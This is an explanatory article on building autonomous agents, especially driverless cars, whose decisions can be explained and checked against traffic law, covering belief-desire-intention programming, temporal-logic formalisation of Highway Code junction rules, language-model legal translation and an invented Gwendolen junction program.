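# Programming and deploying autonomous agents whose decisions can be explained and checked for legality afterwards

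## What makes a machine's decision open to later examination

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue goals, using information about its surroundings. One type of agent makes its main decisions with a program whose beliefs, goals and plans are written in readable code. Engineers can check this code before release, and after an accident an investigator can read it to find out why the agent acted as it did. Researchers have written agents of this kind for satellites, unmanned aircraft and rescue robots. The same question arises with driverless cars on public roads, where a court may want to know why a car acted as it did.

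### What a log of motion leaves out

Some accidents can be explained with little more than a log of what the vehicle and its driver did. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded the following month that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to full, so the pedal's position was enough to show who was in control.

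The same kind of log is much less useful when software is driving. In Santa Monica, California, a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, hit a student on foot. According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at 17 mph, braked, struck the student near its front-right headlight and stopped almost immediately. Those facts fit several explanations. The software may have detected the student late, detected the student in good time but predicted that the student would wait, or classified the student as something that does not step into the road. A graph of speed and steering angle could look much the same in each case, but an engineer would have to fix a different part of the system to prevent the next collision.

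On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. According to the NTSB, the car sent a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Someone watching from the kerb would have seen the car stop, wait and then go for no visible reason. The main reason was probably the worker's reply. But the exchange shows only an input to the decision, not what the driving software did with the reply or whether the car's own cameras had already picked up the stop arms.

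An investigator needs to know what the program treated as true when it made its decision and what goal it was pursuing, and motion data don't include either.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

The most common way to build a program that holds both is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which comes from an account of how people plan. For example, a hungry woman at home believes that she has money and no food. She desires to eat, among other things. Once she decides to go to the shop, she has an intention, which guides what she does next. She walks there, buys food, comes home and eats. She does not reconsider her decision at every corner, although she would if she found the shop shut.

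Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, use a trip to buy food to show what a programmer writes for an agent. Their rule applies when the agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food. The agent then adopts the goal of getting to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of getting home, eats, and adds the belief that it has eaten. Such a rule is a plan, which lists the steps to take when a particular event occurs and particular beliefs hold. "Belief" here means an entry in a data store and doesn't imply that the machine has an inner life.

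Thomas recounts in *A Survey of Agent-Oriented Programming* that researchers first supposed an agent needed only information and motives, and added intentions after the philosopher Michael Bratman showed that these were not sufficient. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued against philosophers who reduced intentions to combinations of desire and belief. He starts from the claim that "we are planning creatures". People settle things in advance, sometimes between options they find equally attractive, and the settled plan then coordinates what they do later. A plan can do this only if its parts are consistent with each other and with what the planner believes. Desires don't have to meet this requirement. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and to finish his paper today, knowing that he cannot do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. Bratman (1987)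 developed this into a theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans, so someone can set out for the shop before deciding what to cook.

Two agents with identical beliefs and desires can act differently because one had already committed to something, so an investigator who knows only an agent's beliefs and desires may be unable to explain its action.

Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford, was largely responsible for the step from philosophy to software. He dates his term "agent-oriented programming" to 1989. Object-oriented programming, a standard way to organise software, builds a system from modules that send each other messages, and lets the programmer decide what each module stores. In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham (1993) specified that each module holds beliefs, commitments, capabilities and choices, and that its messages come in set types such as informing,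 requesting and promising. In one of his scenarios, a worker at a car plant asks a welding robot, Calvin, why it is not ready for his next car. Calvin can explain because its stored state includes its promises to other people.

Shoham took seriously the worry that describing programs in mental terms merely flatters them. In his view anything can be described this way, even a light switch, which can be treated as a cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes somebody wants it to. That description is coherent but useless, because everyone already understands the switch. He asked that before programmers call a component a "belief", they give a precise theory of belief, show that the component obeys it, and show that the theory helps in designing or analysing the machine. Otherwise the name is no more informative than "F112". The test still matters for anyone reading a machine's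 stored reasons, because a variable named *way_clear* explains a decision only if the program used it in deciding.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff arrived at the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design from an engineering problem. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) considers a system that sequences aircraft arriving at an airport. The system gets wind readings from some aircraft at some times, so it stores information and updates it as readings come in. Rao and Georgeff call this information "beliefs" rather than "knowledge" because it can be wrong. The system's desires are its objectives, which may be incompatible, such as landing one flight at 19:00 and the next at 19:01 while getting the most out of the runway. The wind can change, perhaps even during the calculation. Recalculating at every change wastes time the system needs for acting, but if it never recalculates, it will carry out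 plans that no longer work. Rao and Georgeff therefore have the system store its chosen course of action, the intention, and reconsider it only when something significant has changed. Their own system, OASIS, was being tested at Sydney airport when they wrote the paper.

An agent's designer chooses how firmly it keeps its intentions. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, a blindly committed agent rejects any new belief that conflicts with its commitments, a single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops intentions in response, and an open-minded agent will also change its desires. In a self-driving car already entering a junction, this choice helps determine whether the car will still stop if it detects a cyclist late.

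Decision theorists doubted that an agent needs all three of the model's attitudes, sociologists doubted that three are enough, and people who built systems saw little use for logics that computers cannot evaluate efficiently. Rao and Georgeff conceded part of that last complaint and gave up some of the theory's expressive power to get a practical program. One of their simplifications was to drop probabilities, so that an agent either believes something or does not. This makes the agent's reasons easy to read afterwards, but a car whose perception software was barely confident can end up with the same belief as a car whose software was nearly certain, unless someone arranges to keep the confidence figure as well.

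In 1996 Rao published AgentSpeak, a language in which programmers write beliefs and plans directly. Fisher and colleagues call it the key ancestor of most current agent programming languages, whose basic elements are beliefs, goals, events and plans. Its descendants include Jason and Gwendolen. This vocabulary has returned with generative AI. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) maps beliefs onto an agent's memory and intentions onto its queued tool calls, and *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares today's toolkits for language-model agents with Shoham's proposal.

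### The decision-maker and the controller

None of this requires the agent to handle low-level control such as steering. Fisher and colleagues describe a layered design that many autonomous systems share. The bottom layer is the hardware, which includes sensors, engines and actuators. The next layer is continuous control, which may include neural networks as well as conventional control systems. The agent is at the top and makes the high-level choices. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, the autopilot can fly to a destination by itself, and the agent steps in only when the destination changes or something unexpected happens.

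In a driverless car built this way, trained perception software would turn camera and radar signals into percepts, the pieces of information the agent receives, such as "way clear". The agent would choose to enter the junction, and control software would then work out the throttle and steering angle. The agent seldom handles exact sensor values. It gets an alert that a quantity has or has not crossed a threshold, so it has few enough distinct situations to reason about that people can analyse them.

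The older alternative is a hybrid automaton, a single model that switches between states, each with its own equations of motion. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) argue that this design mixes decisions with control, works poorly as the decisions grow more complex, and makes it difficult to extract a high-level account of why the system did something. They acknowledge that engineers had well-developed methods for verifying hybrid automata, and that these methods are hard to apply when the agent is a separate component, as in their own approach.

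Another drawback is that only the top layer has readable reasons, which limits what investigators can learn about an accident. If a neural network misses a cyclist, the agent's beliefs will record the way as clear but will not show why the network missed her.

### Why ask for explicit reasons

Fisher and colleagues observe that people care what ordinary software does and when, but that they also need to know why when software makes its own decisions. A neural network can act autonomously and so count as an agent, but its reasons are often opaque. Fisher and colleagues therefore want a "rational agent", which has explicit reasons for its choices and can explain them if necessary. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) adds a restriction close to Shoham's, treating a system as a rational agent only where there is some benefit in doing so.

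Dennis and colleagues name two benefits. Users who can question a system may come to trust its reasoning over time. A system that needs certification may also have to report on accidents and near misses, and the report should explain the system's choices by the information it had and its goals.

In assigning blame, Fisher and colleagues want to distinguish a robot that causes danger because its beliefs were inaccurate, which they call "innocent", from one that knew of the danger and went ahead. They argue that nobody can guarantee a machine will never reach an unsafe situation, because nobody can model the real world completely, but that it is possible to guarantee the agent never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. They compare this with how we judge people, who behave safely if they take the available information into account and competently pick the safest course they can see.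 Investigators can therefore examine separately whether the agent chose correctly given its beliefs and whether those beliefs were accurate.

The comparison with people has limits. A driver who sincerely thinks the road is empty may still be at fault for not looking properly. It is reasonable to call the program that made the choice "innocent", but the word is much too generous for the whole car if its perception was poor and its maker could have known.

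### Four questions about one bus

Someone who asks "why did it do that?" after an accident often wants several answers, and evidence for one may be worthless for the others. The Austin bus example shows how these answers differ.

Explaining the decision means finding the information, aims and choices that led to the act. The worker's "No" is a large part of that explanation. Whether the act was lawful depends on the rule and the facts. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) notes that passing a stopped school bus with its lights on violates Texas law, and the wrong answer from the worker in Michigan does not change the facts about the bus. A machine can also obey the law for reasons that nobody manages to reconstruct.

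Reliability has to be judged over many runs. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and Waymo had recalled its vehicles in December, the month before the incident. Even a perfect explanation of one decision would not have revealed the pattern of illegal passes. A proof that the agent always chooses well given its beliefs would not show that the car is reliable either, because those beliefs may often be false.

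Responsibility falls on people and companies. In Austin, the candidates might include the worker who answered, whoever designed the prompt, and the company that put the car on the road. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that intention matters to such questions in both criminal and civil cases. But even an accurate list of a machine's stored intentions does not settle what it did intentionally. Bratman gives an example that shows why this is so even for humans. He imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and aiming at a target in each while knowing that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both. He hits one through skill, so he surely hits it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit that target, he must also have intended to hit the other, since he was trying equally hard at both. He would then have had two intentions he knew to be incompatible,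 but his strategy was sensible. So a person can do something intentionally without having intended exactly that.

### An invented collision at a junction

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car stops at a junction, then enters it and hits a cyclist. The car's decision record, a time-stamped account of what the agent received, believed, wanted, chose and did, contains the belief that the way was clear.

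The work of finding out whether that decision was lawful starts long before the collision:

1. Lawyers and engineers turn the rule about giving way into a statement that a program can test.
2. Programmers write the agent that decides when to enter.
3. Before release they check that the agent follows the rule, using model checking, an automatic search through every possible run of the program.
4. Engineers connect the agent to the car's perception software and controls.
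5. The car records its decisions and the reasons for them as it drives, and the law sets some of what it must keep and who may read it.
6. An investigator asks why the car entered, and what it would have done had it believed something else.
7. A court or regulator judges the decision against the rule.

Developers now build many agents on language models, often without hand-written plans that people can read. It is much less clear how many of these steps still apply to such agents.

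## Turning a legal rule into a statement that can be tested

The Highway Code, Britain's official book of road rules, covers junctions in *Using the road (159 to 203)*. Under Rule 170, drivers should look all around and not pull out "until there is a gap large enough for you to do so safely". A person can follow this rule without deciding how many metres make a gap, but a program can't. Nobody can check a program against the rule until someone restates it as a statement that is clearly true or false of a given drive.

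### Always, eventually, until

Most attempts to do this use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. The simplest common version, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats a drive as a sequence of moments. At each moment some basic statements are true and others false, such as *gap* (there is a safe gap at the junction) or *enter* (the car enters the junction). The usual logical signs join them: ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not", → for "if … then". Four more signs deal with time:

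- □ p means that p holds now and at every later moment ("always").
- ◇ p means that p holds now or at some later moment ("eventually").
- ○ p means that p holds at the next moment.
- p U q means that q happens sooner or later, and p holds at every moment before it does ("until").

□ (*red* → ¬*enter*) means that the car never enters the junction on a red light, and ◇ *enter* means that it enters at some point.

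### One junction rule and the choices in it

Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, formalised Rules 170 to 172, the first three of the Code's fourteen junction rules. With their abbreviations shortened, their formula for entering a junction under Rule 170 is:

□ ((*watch* ∧ ¬*crossing* ∧ *gap*) → ((*gap* ∧ ¬*crossing*) U *enter*))

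In words, whenever the car is watching for road users, nobody is crossing, and there is a safe gap, then the gap must remain, with nobody crossing, until the car enters the junction. A companion formula requires the car to give way whenever a road user is crossing. *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, by Alves, Dennis and Fisher, gave an earlier version that ended with ◇ *enter*, so a car could detect a gap, wait, and satisfy the formula by entering after the gap had closed.

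The newer formula fixes that but still isn't quite the rule. Suppose a cautious driver sees a gap, lets it go and takes the next one. The driver has done nothing wrong under Rule 170 but has broken the formula, because the gap did not last until the car entered. Now suppose there is never a gap and the car pulls out anyway, with nobody crossing. The "if" part is never true, so the formula has nothing to object to. Alves and colleagues had already put the missing ban into plain English, as an example of a property to check. In the same symbols it would be:

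□ ((*crossing* ∨ ¬*gap*) → ¬*enter*)

This is much closer to what a driving instructor would mean, but someone still has to decide what each word covers. Rule 170 gives priority to pedestrians who have started to cross, while *crossing* in the formula applies to any road user. *Enter* also covers coming out of a junction onto another road. *Gap* is the broadest term, because Alves and colleagues use it for nearly every situation that calls for extra care, including turning, crossing a road and waiting in a lane to turn. *Watch* doesn't specify how long or how thoroughly the car must look. When Alves and colleagues later built a model with clocks, they had to choose time limits for actions such as waiting, and they point out that no highway code contains these limits.

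The formula also loses the legal distinction between what drivers "MUST" do and what they "should" do, because its "always" operator makes both equally strict. In the Highway Code, "MUST" marks a duty backed by statute, as in Rule 171 (stop at a stop sign) and Rule 172 (give way to traffic on the main road). Rule 170 mostly consists of things drivers "should" do.

If the lawyers and engineers who prepared the rules for the car in the invented collision adopted the formula that bans entering without a gap, they would have had to decide whether *gap* refers to the road or to the agent's beliefs. The car probably broke the rule if *gap* refers to the road, since a cyclist was there, but it complied if *gap* refers to the agent's beliefs, because it had recorded the way as clear. A court will care about what was on the road, but engineers checking the agent before release can mostly check only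 what it does given its beliefs. A careful team would write both versions and keep them separate. It would also have to decide whether a cyclist riding along the main road counts as *crossing* or just makes the gap too small.

Formulas also go out of date when the rules they encode change. The Department for Transport's *Alteration to The Highway Code* lists Rule 170 among dozens of amended rules. Drivers should now give way to pedestrians waiting to cross as well as those already crossing, but the 2021 formulas don't cover those who are waiting. RoSPA's *Sharing the Road* (2023), a factsheet from a British accident-prevention charity, links to government guidance that dates the changes to 29 January 2022, seven months after the formulas appeared. The factsheet also summarises Rule H3, under which motorists turning into or out of a junction should not cut across cyclists going straight ahead.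 None of the three formalised rules contains Rule H3, though the cyclist's lawyer might well start with it.

### What each language can express

LTL can express the order of events, but not distances or durations. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, point out that "until" is about time whereas "safe gap" is about space, which LTL reduces to a yes-or-no label. Their spatial logic divides the road into stretches that a car occupies, stretches that it plans to use and stretches that are free. A safe gap is then a free stretch at least as long as the car needs. The length needed depends on the weather, the road surface and the brakes, and Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, leave it unspecified. The spatial logic's map has no pavements, so it can't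 represent a pedestrian walking up to the kerb, and a pedestrian who crosses is represented as a fixed object taking up the whole width of the road.

Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits to the operators, so it suits deadlines and minimum intervals. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, use it for a Chinese rule against continuous lane changes. They treat two changes in the same direction within 10 seconds as a breach, and note that the rule would be subjective without a specific figure. Signal temporal logic, which is closely related, can also measure how far a car is from breaking a rule. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, consider this useful for duties such as keeping a "sufficient" distance.

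A timed automaton is a diagram of states, with arrows between them and clocks that limit when the system may follow an arrow. In Alves and Schwammberger's automaton for Rule 170, the car starts away from the junction, arrives at it, checks for a safe gap and then drives onto it. A clock makes the check take some time, as it would in a real car. If a pedestrian appears or the gap closes during the check, the car returns to the previous state and looks again. People can follow a diagram like this more easily than a long formula, and existing model-checking tools can search it.

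Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs people write in it. According to Manas and colleagues, Rizaldi and colleagues used it to formalise several traffic rules and to verify rules such as keeping a safe distance. It offers the strongest guarantees of these languages but takes the most work. Wan and colleagues object that it needs many basic definitions and works only for certain kinds of traffic rule.

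Prolog, a programming language based on facts and if-then rules, is better suited to conditions and exceptions. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a Prolog program of 313 rules, translated by hand from the 307 rules of the UK Highway Code. The program has more rules than the Code, even though it omits those that don't apply to autonomous cars, because a single rule in the Code often needs several in Prolog. The program reports which rules currently apply and labels each action "must" or "should", and the system driving the car decides what to do. Prolog's main weakness here is in expressing time, since it has no built-in "until".

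### Exceptions, conflicts and vague words

Rule 174 bans drivers from entering a box junction, an area with criss-cross yellow lines, until their exit is clear. But a driver turning right may enter and wait if blocked only by oncoming traffic or by other vehicles waiting to turn right. A formula containing only the ban would flag every such turn as an offence. The modeller can write the exception into the "if" part, which works well for one exception, but the formula becomes hard to read after four or five. Manas and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps exceptions in layers above a base rule. For example, the base rule might forbid crossing a solid line, while a layer above it lets a car cross carefully to get round a stalled vehicle. A monitor can then record both that the car crossed the line and that an exception covered it.

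Some exceptions are harder to test because they depend on something that never happened. Under Rule 175 a driver may pass an amber light if the car is so close to the line that stopping might cause a collision. To test this, someone has to estimate what would have happened if the driver had braked.

Rules can also conflict. Rule 175 requires drivers to stop unless the light is green, while Rule 177 lets them proceed on a green filter arrow. Alves and Schwammberger give a similar example and plan to run the automata for different rules side by side in a model checker, to find situations where one rule forbids what another allows. This would find conflicts but not settle them. A "rulebook" could settle them by ranking the rules, so that a car may break a lower rule only to keep a higher one. In Censi and colleagues' version, discussed by Manas and colleagues, not harming pedestrians comes above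 traffic law, and traffic law comes above local customs such as taking turns to merge. Alves and Schwammberger don't think a single ranking can work everywhere and expect priorities to depend on the situation. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* leaves the car free to obey either or neither of two conflicting "should" rules. This is faithful to the Code, but it gives an investigator little basis for criticising the choice.

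Vague words usually need a number, and researchers have taken these numbers from quite different sources. German law requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance". Manas and colleagues recount that Maierhofer and colleagues quantified this by consulting legal experts and drawing on court rulings and the German rule of thumb of half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 50 metres at 100 km/h. Yu and colleagues instead studied hundreds of human lane changes to find how far a car typically drifts sideways before it interferes with others. McLachlan and colleagues allowed cars to go 5% over the speed limit, to match how the police enforce it. These sources don't deserve equal weight, because a court ruling has legal authority, while data on human driving show what people do, including violations that go unpunished. The 5% tolerance treats lenient enforcement as legal permission, although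 no legislature granted it.

Traffic rules also vary by place and over time. Turning right on a red light is legal in most US states but illegal in some other countries. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds that speed limits differ between cities in the same country and that amendments take effect on set dates. Some designs keep the rules in a separate database so that a car can switch to another set without changes to the rest of its program, but someone still has to formalise each set.

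### Checking the translation

A formula can be perfectly precise and still not mean what the rule means. Rule 172 requires drivers to give way to traffic on the main road when they emerge from a junction with broken white lines. Alves and colleagues print a formula with this structure:

□ ((*on_road* ∧ *enter*) ∧ ((*broken_line* ∨ *give_way_sign*) → *give_way*))

Taken literally, the formula requires the car to be on a road and entering a junction at every moment. The middle ∧ should be an arrow, because their English explanation uses "when" there. Schwammberger and Alves reprint the formula with the same error. Proofreading isn't enough to catch such mistakes, since people who know the logic well can miss them.

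Wan and colleagues write each rule twice, once in MTL and once as a state machine, and have a program search for any case in which the two disagree. They also list properties that a correct version must have. For the lane-change rule, one property is that a driver who moves left, then right, then left again has not made continuous lane changes. A simple formula that bans any second move in the same direction within 10 seconds wrongly flags this driver, and the check caught the error. Their full formula passed a search of more than 16 million states. However, the formula, the state machine and the properties all rest on one team's reading of the law, so if that reading is wrong, all three can be wrong even when they agree. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't absolutely guarantee the state machine's accuracy.

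Independent translations reduce this risk. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models each formalise ten provisions of EU law, on subjects from data protection to state aid. A solver then looked for every combination of facts for which two versions gave opposite results. Of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare, about half differed on at least one case. Pairs with more shared structure did not differ on noticeably fewer cases, so an expert who only compares the outlines of two formalisations will miss many differences in their results.

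One of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, also turned 148 representative disagreements into short stories that a lawyer could judge. In one, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four translations of the EU's AI Act prohibited the system and four did not, because of an exception whose wording the European Commission and civil-society groups also interpret differently. In another story, about a gym contract, one translation was wrong because it required two conditions when either was enough. Two of the gym translations also shared a different mistake, which comparing those two could not reveal because the solver finds only disagreements.

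### Language models as translators

Formalising a whole traffic code by hand takes experts a lot of work, and they have to redo much of it whenever the law changes. Two papers from 2026 use language models instead.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, used a single prompt to have OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translate a traffic rule into Prolog. The model first identifies who does what, under which conditions, and whether the rule requires, forbids or permits it. It then describes the scene, including facts the rule leaves unstated, such as that a solid white line separates opposing traffic. Next it writes the Prolog, and finally it presents the rule, the scene, the code and a short explanation in a fixed format for a person to review.

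The test set was 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. In hand grading, the four-stage prompt got 15 right, a plain prompt with 19 worked examples got 12, and a similar prompt that started from a simplified, more regular form of English got 11. The four-stage prompt's lead was modest. On one rule, about crossing an edge line to park on the verge, only the two simpler prompts were right.

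The errors are more informative than the totals. The plain prompt turned a lane for traffic going "straight ahead or turning left" into one for traffic doing both. None of the prompts captured a rule that drivers must not start overtaking *because* the lane is too narrow to do it without crossing the line. Rules such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become flat bans with no "until", partly because of Prolog. The model also wrote conditions such as *safe_distance* without a number, and it didn't reliably establish which of two conflicting rules takes priority. GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, and newer ones may well avoid the errors in logic, but they still can't extract a number that the law doesn't contain.

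Jian and colleagues built a system that finds the legal provisions that apply to the scene in front of a car. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each provision with tags from a tree of 227 scene features, such as "T-intersection". For each tag, they trained a short sequence of numerical inputs that helps a small language model, Qwen3-8B, judge whether a provision involves that feature. The system retrieves a provision only if all of its tags are present in the scene. The language model then sorts the provision's contents into what the car must do and what it must not do.

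They scored the matching of provisions to tags with F1, which penalises both missed and false matches and has a maximum of 1. Their method scored 0.80, against 0.51 for the best alternative and 0.30 for the same model with no help. The unaided model missed few correct tags but added far too many wrong ones. For example, if a provision mentioned traffic lights, the model often added tags for intersections and crosswalks, presumably because the three tend to occur together.

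To test the requirements, Jian and colleagues reduced 5,897 driving scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of features and wrote the correct answers by hand. The method scored 0.73 on duties and 0.77 on bans, about twice as high as the best alternatives. These scores are weak evidence of legal accuracy because they measure how many words the model's answer shares with the correct one, and "stop before the line" shares most of its words with "stop after the line". Without the method, the same base model did well on driving-licence questions close to the legal text but badly at working out what the law required in a particular scene. Jian and colleagues also used their method to monitor 20 automated vehicles in a field test.

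### Rewriting the law or fitting the machine to it

Wan and colleagues describe a consensus in the car industry and among traffic authorities that autonomous vehicles must follow the same laws as human drivers. A good argument for this is that people on the road rely on common rules to predict each other, and a cyclist approaching a junction shouldn't have to work out whether the car waiting there has a human driver. On this view, a formula is only a translation of the law, and the legal text takes precedence where the two differ.

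Others want to adapt at least some of the rules. The main proposal is a digital highway code, a machine-readable version of the rules of the road. Its supporters begin by translating the existing rules but soon find things to change. Alves and colleagues found that Rules 175 and 176, both about traffic lights, overlap, and they suggest combining them into a new rule. Alves and Schwammberger observe that a driverless car does not need a ban on checking a phone, but does need some rule for signs covered in graffiti, or it may wait forever at one. Manas and colleagues note that human drivers at a four-way stop expect each other to edge forward, which is sometimes technically an offence, and that a car that never does so might not get across. Jian and colleagues argue more broadly that traffic regulation should move beyond its human-centred design as more vehicles become automated.

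Alves and colleagues call this a trade-off between changing the existing code as little as possible and writing new rules that suit machines. A reasonable compromise would leave drivers' duties alone and have a public body publish the missing numbers, since otherwise each manufacturer will choose its own safe gap. Numbers won't cover every situation, though. The Law Commission, a public body that reviews the law, consulted on automated vehicles in 2018. Its summary of the responses, which Alves and colleagues quote, says it is impossible to predict every future scenario and unrealistic to ask developers to prescribe a vehicle's behaviour in each one. It also raises the idea of a forum on applying road rules to autonomous vehicles. The forum would interpret phrases such as "safe gap" and look for additions to the Highway Code to cover conflicts that human drivers now settle with a wave.

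## Writing the decision-maker in an agent programming language

Once lawyers and engineers have settled what the junction rule requires, programmers write the agent to follow it. In an agent programming language, they write a set of plans rather than one list of instructions that runs from top to bottom. A ready-made program called an interpreter chooses which plan to use from moment to moment. Anyone reading the plans after an accident also has to know how the interpreter chooses, because the same plans can produce different behaviour in another language.

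### The reasoning cycle

The interpreter repeats a loop called the reasoning cycle for as long as the agent runs. The steps below follow the order that *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) defines for AgentSpeak. The first step comes from Jason because AgentSpeak itself has no mechanism for updating beliefs, as *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) points out.

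1. The agent takes in percepts and updates its beliefs.
2. It reads messages from other agents.
3. It picks one event to deal with, such as a new belief or a new goal.
4. It finds the relevant plans, which are those written for that event.
5. It keeps only the applicable plans, which are those whose conditions hold given its current beliefs.
6. It picks one applicable plan and adds it to its intentions.
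7. It picks one intention and carries out the next step in it.

*Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) notes that a Jason agent handles only one event and executes only one action per cycle. If three things happen at once, the agent needs three cycles to deal with them, and a list of its actions alone could suggest that it ignored two of them. If there is no new event, or no plan applies to it, the agent skips to the last step and continues with an existing intention.

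The agent checks a plan's conditions when it picks the plan and doesn't check them again before each later step. A five-step plan can therefore still be running several cycles after its conditions stop being true.

### Trigger, guard and body

A plan in Gwendolen has the form `trigger : guard <- body`, and AgentSpeak uses the same order. The trigger is the event that makes the plan relevant, usually a new goal (`+!goal`) or a new belief (`+belief`). The guard is the condition that makes the plan applicable. In Gwendolen, `B x` in a guard means the agent believes x, and `~B x` means it doesn't.

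`~B x` means only that the agent does not believe `x`. An agent satisfies `~B cyclist` if it has checked and found no cyclist, but also if its camera has failed and it has received no other report of one. Guards that allow a car to move should therefore require the agent to hold a belief rather than lack one.

The body lists what the agent does. The agent can add a belief (`+x`), delete one (`-x`), adopt another goal or call an action, which is code outside the plans that operates something such as a motor. In a rescue simulation by Dennis and colleagues, one robot searches a grid for buried people and another lifts rubble. When the lifting robot comes to believe that a person is at a certain position, a plan with an empty guard gives it the goal of freeing that person. Further plans for this goal have the robot go to the position, lift rubble until it believes the area is clear, and then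 lift the person out.

### A program for the junction

The program below is invented, like the car it controls. It is written in Gwendolen's style and has six plans.

```
GWENDOLEN

:name: car

:Initial Goals:
across [achieve]

:Plans:
+!across [achieve] : { B approaching } <- stop_at_line;                       // 1
+!across [achieve] : { B at_line, ~B looked } <- look_around, +looked;        // 2
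+!across [achieve] : { B at_line, B looked, ~B way_clear } <- wait, -looked;  // 3
+!across [achieve] : { B at_line, B looked, B way_clear } <- enter, -looked;  // 4
+!across [achieve] : { B in_junction, ~B hazard } <- drive_on;                // 5
+!across [achieve] : { B in_junction, B hazard } <- brake;                    // 6
```

The first line names the language and the second names the agent. The agent starts with one goal, to be across the junction. The word `achieve` makes it keep trying until it believes `across`, so whenever a plan runs out of steps before then, the agent chooses a plan again.

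Plan 1 stops the car at the line. Plan 2 applies when the car is at the line and hasn't looked. The car looks around and then adds the belief `looked`. Plan 3 applies if the car has looked but doesn't believe the way is clear. The car waits briefly and deletes `looked`, so it has to look again. Plan 4 enters the junction if the car has looked and believes the way is clear. Plans 5 and 6 take the car onwards, or brake if it believes there is a hazard.

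The run below assumes that perception software reports exactly one position at a time, that it reports `way_clear` only while the car is at the line, and that each action finishes before the next cycle. A van is passing when the car arrives.

| Cycle | Beliefs | Plan | Step carried out | Steps left in the intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approaching | 1 | stop_at_line | none |
| 2 | at_line | 2 | look_around | +looked |
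| 3 | at_line | 2 | +looked | none |
| 4 | at_line, looked | 3 | wait | -looked |
| 5 | at_line, looked, way_clear | 3 | -looked | none |
| 6 | at_line, way_clear | 2 | look_around | +looked |
| 7 | at_line, way_clear | 2 | +looked | none |
| 8 | at_line, looked, way_clear | 4 | enter | -looked |
| 9 | in_junction, looked | 4 | -looked | none |
| 10 | in_junction | 5 | drive_on | none |
| 11 | across | none | the agent drops the achieved goal | none |

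By cycle 5 the van has gone and the agent already believes that the way is clear. It doesn't enter yet because it is still committed to plan 3, and then it has to look again. If its beliefs are true, the entry is lawful, because the car stopped, looked and found a safe gap with nobody crossing. The agent could go through exactly the same cycles in the collision, since a false `way_clear` has the same effect on plan 4 as a true one.

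Running the program by hand also exposes some weaknesses. If a programmer swapped the two steps in plan 4, the agent would spend a cycle deleting `looked` and then enter without checking `way_clear` again. Plan 5 lets the car continue when the agent lacks a certain belief, so a failed sensor would keep the car moving. And if a hazard appeared at cycle 9, the agent would finish its housekeeping before braking. A plan with the trigger `+hazard` could avoid this delay by starting a separate intention to brake. But the agent would still have its intention to drive on, and the programmer would have to make sure that braking took priority.

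All six plans have the law built into their guards. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) handles the rule on stop signs differently: the vehicle stops, then checks a separate set of rules to see whether it has permission to enter. Lawyers can read those rules without reading the plans, and engineers can change them separately. But an investigator then needs both programs, because the agent's belief that it had permission explains little without the rule that produced it.

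### Jason, GOAL and Gwendolen compared

The junction program would need changes in another language. In Jason, a goal such as `!across` starts a plan, and the goal ends when the plan's steps are finished, wherever the car is. A Jason programmer would end the first five or six plans with `!across` to make the agent try again. In GOAL, a goal describes a state of the world, and the agent keeps the goal until it believes that state has been reached. GOAL has no stored intentions, so at each cycle the agent picks an action that its rules allow.

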